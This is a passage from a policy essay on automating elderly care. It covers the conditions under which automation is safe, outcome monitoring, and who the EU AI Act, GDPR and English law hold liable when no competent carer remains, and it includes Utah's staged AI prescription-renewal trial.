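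A matching file proves that the code is right, but not that anybody understands it. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports Encounter's view that research was the main purpose of decompilation, and that many of the people now releasing AI-made versions have no idea how the code works. Players may not care, but anyone who later wants to change the game might, because a new feature can't be checked against the original.

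The current projects also draw on the work of earlier volunteers. According to TechSpot, many of the recent successes finished work that people had already spent five or six years on, and relied on tools that had matured over the same period. One of those tools, objdiff, which compares code with the original, comes from Encounter.

### Conditions the cases share

These services share four features, to varying degrees. They have a narrow specification, so designers can state in advance what the machine must do. They have an independent outcome check, which measures whether the work was done right without relying on the system that did it or on a practitioner's opinion. They have a safe state, in which the machine can wait for help without making things worse. They also still have a trade of maintainers or testers who look after the equipment and the checks.

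| Case | Narrow specification | Independent outcome check | Safe state | Living trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts | Move between floors within set limits | Examiner trips the safety gear | Stopped, brake on | Mechanics and examiners |
| Driverless metros | Run on a separate track | Physical tests, accident investigations | Stopped, or at the next station | Controllers, signalling engineers |
| Tuberculosis screening | Score one disease on one type of image | Sputum test | Refer the person for a test | Laboratory technicians |
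| Decompilation | Reproduce an existing file | Byte-for-byte comparison | Reject the code, keep the original | Volunteers, now fewer |

The safe state matters most when a failure can kill within seconds, which is why lift designers work so hard to make sure the car stops. Decompilers hardly need one, since a bad attempt harms nobody. The check matters most where a failure looks like success, as with a missed case of tuberculosis or code that is plausible but wrong. It matters less for a stuck lift, because that failure is obvious.

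Arguably, a fifth condition is that users can raise the alarm. Lift passengers press a button, metro passengers use the intercom, and people with a worsening cough go back to the clinic. Many care home residents could do none of these things.

### Applying the conditions to care

Five ordinary care tasks meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Task | Narrow specification | Independent outcome check | Safe state | Trade outside care |
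|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | Yes for dispensing, less so for deciding | Tablet counts, some blood tests | Depends on the drug | Pharmacists |
| Falls | Yes for detecting, no for preventing | Hospital records, for serious injuries | None until somebody arrives | Ambulance crews, physiotherapists |
| Feeding | Amount served, but not safe swallowing | Weight, after some weeks | Stopping, for a few hours | Dietitians, speech therapists |
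| Distress | No | Very little if the resident cannot speak | None | Nurses in hospitals and hospices |
| Companionship | No | The resident's own account | Switching off, which leaves the resident alone | None needed |

Dispensing medicine comes closest to working without a practitioner nearby. A prescription states the drug, dose and time, and a pharmacist who visits every week can count what is left in the machine. But the count would not show that a resident had dropped a Parkinson's tablet under the bed. A better check would confirm that the resident had swallowed it. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration approved an antipsychotic tablet with a sensor that sends a signal from the stomach, so such a check is practical, but very few medicines come in this form.

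The safe state for medication depends on the drug. If a machine cannot determine whether a resident has taken a daily cholesterol tablet, it can skip the dose with little risk. With insulin or a Parkinson's drug, a second dose and a missed dose may both do harm, so the machine has no safe state. A provider could sort its residents' prescriptions on this basis and automate the ones with little risk from a skipped dose much sooner than the rest.

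There is a similar division between detecting falls and preventing them. Detecting a fall is a narrow task, and an engineer can test a sensor by lying on the floor in front of it, much as an examiner tests a lift. But a stopped lift can wait an hour for a mechanic with little danger, while a frail person on a cold floor needs help sooner. Preventing falls is a much broader task, since the cause might be a loose slipper, a new sleeping tablet or an infection.

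A feeding machine can measure how much food leaves the plate, but it would have much more trouble detecting food that has gone into the airway, which may not make the resident cough. Hospitals would still have speech therapists, who assess swallowing as well as speech, and they could test how a resident swallows when fed by the machine. Their assessment would go out of date as the resident's condition changed, and somebody would have to notice when it did.

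Responding to distress meets almost none of the conditions. A resident who cries out may be in pain, frightened, cold or remembering something, and each calls for a different response. Software could measure how often a resident cries out and try to reduce it, but sedating the resident would also reduce it. Any specification simple enough to check automatically would reward the wrong treatment in some cases.

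Companionship is different because judging it takes no professional training. Residents who can speak can say whether they enjoy a machine's company, and a friend or a daughter may judge this better than a nurse. Poor companionship is also less urgent than a missed dose. But when residents cannot speak and have no visitors, nobody checks the companionship a machine provides.

Even the more promising tasks qualify only in part. A provider might reasonably automate fall detection and the dispensing of medicines for which dosing errors are unlikely to do serious harm, provided that somebody nearby could respond. That would not justify automating all of a resident's care, because much of what carers do falls outside these tasks.

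### Could outcome data replace the laboratory test?

An optimist could reply that care already has an equivalent of the sputum test, because people who have never worked as carers can measure falls, weight and hospital admissions. If residents of automated homes fell less often, kept their weight and went to hospital no more than other people their age, it would seem perverse to call their care bad because no carer had watched it.

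There is a strong case for judging care by residents' outcomes, which reflect everything that happens to them, including things no designer thought to specify. Outcomes could also show that automated care was better than human care, which is poor in some homes.

They work much more slowly than a sputum test, however, and need many more people, because chance variation can hide a change in a single home's falls, as it can in its deaths. A home with 40 residents that normally has 60 falls a year would have about 72 if a software update made them 20% more common, and its managers could well put the increase down to a bad year. Twenty such homes with the same software would normally have about 300 falls a quarter, and a rise to 360 would be hard to explain by chance. Pooled figures could therefore reveal the fault within months, although in practice it would take longer because a few residents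 account for many of the falls.

In a home without staff, though, the count of falls would come mostly from the system's own sensors. Hospital records are independent, but they cover only the falls that put someone in hospital. If one fall in 20 does, the 20 homes would have about 60 such falls a year, and a 20% rise would again be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Hospital admissions are also a weak measure if the system itself decides when to call an ambulance. A system that misses pneumonia may send fewer people to hospital and so appear to work well, though the failure would eventually show up in the number of deaths. The tuberculosis programme in Uganda had a milder version of this problem, because the software's scores determined who took the test that would show whether those scores were right.

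Weight is probably the best of the three. A scale can be separate from the feeding machine, costs little and needs no expert to read it. Still, a resident who weighs 60 kg may take several weeks to lose 3 kg, and fluid from a failing heart can hide the loss. Even a loss that does show up might be caused by the machine, bad teeth, cancer or grief. It shows only that someone needs to look for the cause, whereas a positive sputum test leads to a known treatment.

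Care programmes could therefore use outcome data as screening programmes use WHO's calibration studies, to measure how well a system performs on average and whether an adjustment has helped. The data would seldom protect a resident whose care went wrong that day, whereas in screening a sputum test can protect a person the software has flagged.

A provider could get closer to the laboratory test by sending outside nurses to examine residents chosen at random, including those the system reports as well. Examining four residents a week in each of the 20 homes would make about 4,160 examinations a year. If the nurses found a problem the system had missed in 2% of these, the provider would learn of about 83 problems and could estimate how common they were. Each resident would be examined only about once every ten weeks, so the nurses would almost certainly not catch the missed tablet. The method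 also relies partly on a practitioner's opinion, unless the nurses record only what they can measure, such as weight, pressure sores and the level of a drug in the blood.

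## Who the law holds responsible when no competent person is left

An outside nurse may find a pressure sore that a care home's machines missed, but she does not have to explain how it happened or compensate the resident. The law determines who must do so, and much of it assumes that a capable person was there to prevent the harm.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This includes being able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias.

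Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems, which the Act calls deployers, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The Act doesn't define the necessary competence or require anyone to test it. Technical standards should eventually supply some of the detail, but the legal researcher Johann Laux says in the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast *The Human Interface* that work on them is far behind.

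The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left the wording of both articles unchanged but delayed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses of AI listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

The amendments also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. They must now take measures to help staff learn about it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Even the stricter version would have done little for care, because it covered only knowledge of AI, and a manager could understand AI well without being able to recognise dehydration.

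Whether Articles 14 and 26 apply to a care system depends largely on the purpose for which its maker sells it.

| System | Likely status | Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that decides who gets public care | High-risk (Annex III) | Both, from December 2027 |
| Software that ranks emergency calls | High-risk (Annex III) | Both, from December 2027 |
| Software that diagnoses illness or guides treatment | High-risk if it needs outside approval as a medical device | Both, from August 2028 |
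| Robot sold as machinery | Machinery law applies instead | Similar design rules due by August 2028, but no equivalent of Article 26 planned |
| Companion robot | Usually high-risk only if it reads emotions from faces or voices | Usually neither |

A bed sensor could be a medical device if its maker sells it to detect illness, but not if the maker sells it only to reassure relatives. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on such questions, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. A home could automate much of its care with products that fall outside Article 26.

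Older designs may also be exempt. If a maker lawfully sold one unit before the Act's cut-off date, it can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A private care home could therefore install a new machine in 2030 without having to assign a competent person to oversee it.

### Meaningful human involvement

Data protection law has its own test of human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that computers make alone when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as cutting someone's care hours. An organisation can't avoid the restriction by having an employee approve the result automatically. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that the reviewer must be allowed to overturn the decision and understand the evidence well enough to judge it.

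A manager who has never worked in care would struggle to pass this test, so a court might well treat the decision as fully automated. The decision could still be lawful, for example if the resident had explicitly consented to it, although someone with advanced dementia could not give that consent. The home would usually also have to let residents ask for a person to intervene, and once its care workers had gone it might have nobody competent to intervene. Article 22 covers only decisions, so it would probably not help a resident whose illness the software failed to notice.

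Britain has replaced Article 22 with provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that also depend on "meaningful human involvement". It has kept tighter limits on decisions that use health data. The EU's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### A home with a manager who has never done care work

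Suppose a company in England uses AI to run a care home. The home's named manager used to run a hotel and has never done care work. Monitoring software records that a resident is eating less and sleeping more, but classifies both changes as normal. The manager sees a green light on the dashboard and does nothing. Four days later the resident goes to hospital with pneumonia and never walks again.

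An English care home must normally have a manager registered with the Care Quality Commission (CQC). The regulations require the manager to have the qualifications, competence, skills and experience necessary for the job, so CQC should probably have refused to register someone without them. The company might reply that an automated home needs a manager with experience of running machines. If unsafe care has caused avoidable harm, CQC can prosecute both the company and the manager. Either can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent it.

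Inexperience would not excuse the manager in a civil claim. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver. In practice, the resident's lawyers would probably sue the company, which is more likely to have insurance.

The company must usually pay for its employees' negligence, but in an automated home few employees do anything that could be negligent. A resident could instead rely on *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), in which the Supreme Court held that organisations looking after vulnerable people can owe them a duty that they cannot pass on to contractors, and gave care home residents as a likely example. The company therefore could not avoid liability by blaming a careless software contractor. CQC, the regulator, takes a similar view. VODG's *AI in Adult Social Care*, a legal adviser's note for care providers,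 explains that they remain accountable for decisions whether or not they used AI.

The resident would still have to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Today, hiring a manager who knows nothing about care would be good evidence of carelessness, because a court could compare the home with others. Courts often apply the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), which asks whether a responsible body of people in the same profession would have acted as the defendant did. After withdrawal, that body might consist of other managers of automated homes, who would have trusted the green light too. A court can reject a common practice as illogical, but it would need expert witnesses to explain why.

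Criminal law has a clearer gap. Under the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, a care company commits an offence if its grossly poor management contributes to an individual ill-treating or wilfully neglecting a person in their care. If machines do all the caring, there may be no such individual, however badly the company runs the home. Corporate manslaughter does not require a guilty individual, but it applies only when somebody dies.

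The developer could be liable under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. The Act covers software inside a device, but it is less clear whether it covers software sold separately. A producer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The resident would have to prove that the software was defective, and one missed infection might not be enough, since even a good product will miss some.

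A new Product Liability Directive will soon make it easier for claimants in the EU to seek compensation. It explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The lawyer Htin explains in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that courts must presume that an AI system caused the harm if the claimant shows that this is likely but the system's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

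The directive covers manufacturers and suppliers, while national law determines whether a care home must pay. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a proposal that would have made it easier to sue users of AI for negligence. Once Article 26 applies, though, authorities will be able to fine a home for putting an unqualified person in charge of a high-risk system. The maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

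CQC is the least likely party to pay compensation. English courts rarely hold a regulator liable in negligence for failing to prevent harm caused by others. The family could complain to an ombudsman about CQC's decision to register the manager, but this would be a poor substitute for damages. VODG's adviser doubts that CQC has the expertise and resources to assess complex AI systems, so it might not have recognised the problem even if it had inspected the home a week earlier.

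### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

Laux cites two Boeing crashes that many people first blamed on the pilots, although an automated system had kept pushing the planes' noses down. Htin's main example is less clear-cut. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian after its software misclassified her. Uber settled with her family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Htin argues that people inevitably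 lose concentration when they monitor a system that usually works, but this driver could see the road and had a brake pedal.

The hotel manager had much less chance of preventing the harm, because the dashboard showed nothing wrong and the manager would not have known what to look for in the resident. But unlike the Boeing pilots, the manager had accepted a job without knowing how to do it. It would be fair to hold the manager partly responsible for that, but the company chose the manager, bought the software and decided not to employ anyone who could recognise pneumonia.

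### A duty that nobody can perform

Htin goes further, arguing that a regulator that requires people to do something they cannot reliably do is "mandating a breach of duty", because just running the system puts the organisation in breach. Courts might then find negligence whenever something goes wrong.

Htin analyses this with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent if they omit a precaution and:

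B < P × L

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a nurse on call would cost a care home £60,000 a year and would prevent a 10% yearly risk of a £1 million loss. The expected harm, *PL*, is £100,000 a year, which is more than the nurse would cost, so the home is negligent if it does without the nurse.

If the software detects patterns that no human can see, nobody can check its output. The burden of checking, *B*, is then effectively infinite, so omitting the check is not negligent. This seems to contradict the claim that negligence becomes automatic. Htin answers that judges who can't work out what a reasonable person should have done may rely on hindsight and treat the accident as proof of carelessness. This prediction is plausible, but courts have decided few such cases.

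The formula also suggests that legal standards could fall as workers leave. If nurses became so scarce that the same cover cost £150,000, the home would no longer be negligent for going without it. English judges weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk, though they do not apply the formula mechanically.

The impossibility of finding a competent carer is a much better defence for a care home's manager than for the company that runs it. While competent carers still exist, the company can hire one, take fewer residents or decide not to open. Even after the occupation has disappeared, it can comply by not using the AI system. But if the residents have no other source of care, that could leave them worse off than they would be in a home with imperfect oversight.

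There is also a good case for naming a responsible person. A manager who could face prosecution has a reason to insist on a competent deputy or turn down the job, and either choice makes it harder for the company to run the home without experienced staff. Britain applied this idea to banks after the financial crisis. Since 2016, regulators have had to approve banks' senior managers, who can face penalties if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in the areas they run.

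Holding a manager responsible works only if the manager has real authority and there are competent people to hire. Otherwise the company can pay somebody to take the blame. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) could check the manager's authority by asking whether they control the staffing budget and can stop admissions or switch off a machine without permission from head office.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

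Lawmakers can reduce human review in stages, an approach the American state of Utah is testing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows software from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including ropinirole for Parkinson's disease and donepezil for dementia. The software cannot start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs. Utah waived rules that would have prevented this, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

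| Phase | Patients in the original agreement | What licensed physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since tightened the conditions for leaving phase 1. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions separately, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the state must approve the move to phase 2.

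Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians considered renewal appropriate 97% of the time. When the software referred a case to a physician on clinical grounds, reviewers agreed 69% of the time and otherwise thought it had been too cautious.

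These results are encouraging, but they come from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review. The trial was also still in phase 1 after seven months, so the figures do not measure how safe the software is with less supervision. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits either, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The initial term ran to October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state.

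The phase 1 sample is small for finding rare errors. If one renewal in 500 had a serious error, 250 reviews would have a 39% chance of including one. Reviewing 1,250 renewals would raise the chance to 92%. In phase 3, if the software issued 1,000 renewals a month, physicians would review 50 to 100 of them and have a 10% to 18% chance of seeing a serious error in any month.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and recommended that the state suspend the trial immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in its reply that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The board and the state have since formed a joint working group.

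In Utah, a licensed physician's name appears on every prescription renewal, but the state has agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being named if they do not deal directly with the patient. This protects their licences from errors they had no chance to prevent, but it also removes one of their reasons to check renewals closely. Patients can still sue, and the company must have insurance or set aside its own money to cover claims. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello says that courts have not yet worked out who is liable in such cases. She also warns that approval for one use of AI can quickly lead to much wider use. Utah has already approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric drugs.

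### Whether staged permission would suit care

Other schemes reduce supervision differently. Japan's care homes cut their staffing only after a trial has ended, whereas Utah plans to continue collecting physicians' judgements after it stops requiring approval in advance. Utah's Phase 2 in particular should reveal errors that the software makes when no physician reviews its decisions before they reach the pharmacy. Under the AI Act, developers can test some high-risk systems on the public before selling them, usually for no more than six months. Qualified people must oversee these tests and be able to reverse the system's decisions. The 2026 amendments extended this option to medical devices.

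Care providers could use Utah's phases for a narrow task, such as dispensing medicines for which a missed dose does little harm. But Utah compares the software with physicians, who still renew prescriptions elsewhere every day. A care provider would have to complete the first two phases while it still had experienced carers, and would need outside nurses for the third. It would also need a rule for returning to full review if errors rise. Utah can end its agreement at any time, but its published phases don't make that return automatic.

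### Three legal options

The simplest option is to forbid care homes to operate without carers on site. Inspectors could enforce this easily, and it would help some people keep their caring skills. However, requiring carers to be present does not ensure that they are competent. In a valley where nobody will take the job, a ban could also close the home and force its residents to move far away. A ban is easier to justify for tasks that cannot be safely paused, such as giving insulin or responding to distress, than for all care.

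Requiring proof of competence deals with the problem more directly. The World Economic Forum's article proposes that overseers be required to show they can override a system. Laux similarly argues that a company can hand an overseer two sheets of instructions and tick a box, but has to test the overseer afterwards to find out whether the instructions worked. He accepts that such testing is slow and expensive.

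A legislature could add a test to Article 26, although the recent change to Article 4 suggests that the EU is moving away from such requirements. Experienced carers would need to write the test before they left, because whoever sets it has to know the right answers. If eventually nobody could pass, the requirement would become a ban, but the regulator would at least know that nobody competent was left.

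Strict liability would make the operator or developer pay for harm even if neither had been careless. This would be especially useful after human workers have withdrawn, because a court would not have to decide what a competent carer would have done. Htin prefers a reformed law of negligence, arguing that strict liability could discourage innovation and open-source development and is poorly suited to systems that change after sale. The last objection is weak if the developer controls the updates, because the developer can also test them.

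A more serious problem in care is that somebody has to discover the harm and connect it to the machine. When the woman with Parkinson's disease missed her tablet, her daughter noticed only that she sounded slow, and few families would take legal action over that. Damages may also be low, because most residents have no earnings to lose and English law gives bereavement damages to spouses and some partners but not to adult children. A company might therefore find it cheaper to pay an occasional claim than to employ a nurse.

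If a country adopts strict liability for automated care, the operator should usually pay first. Residents know who runs their home, and the operator decides how many people to employ and who responds to alarms. The operator could then recover the money from the developer if the software was at fault. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 takes a similar approach to self-driving cars. The insurer compensates the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible.

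Operators would need compulsory insurance, because a small company could go bankrupt after one serious claim. Htin notes that insurers can also compare accidents across many companies and charge more for those that skip worthwhile precautions. An insurer that had to pay for every missed infection might refuse to cover a home whose manager could not recognise one.
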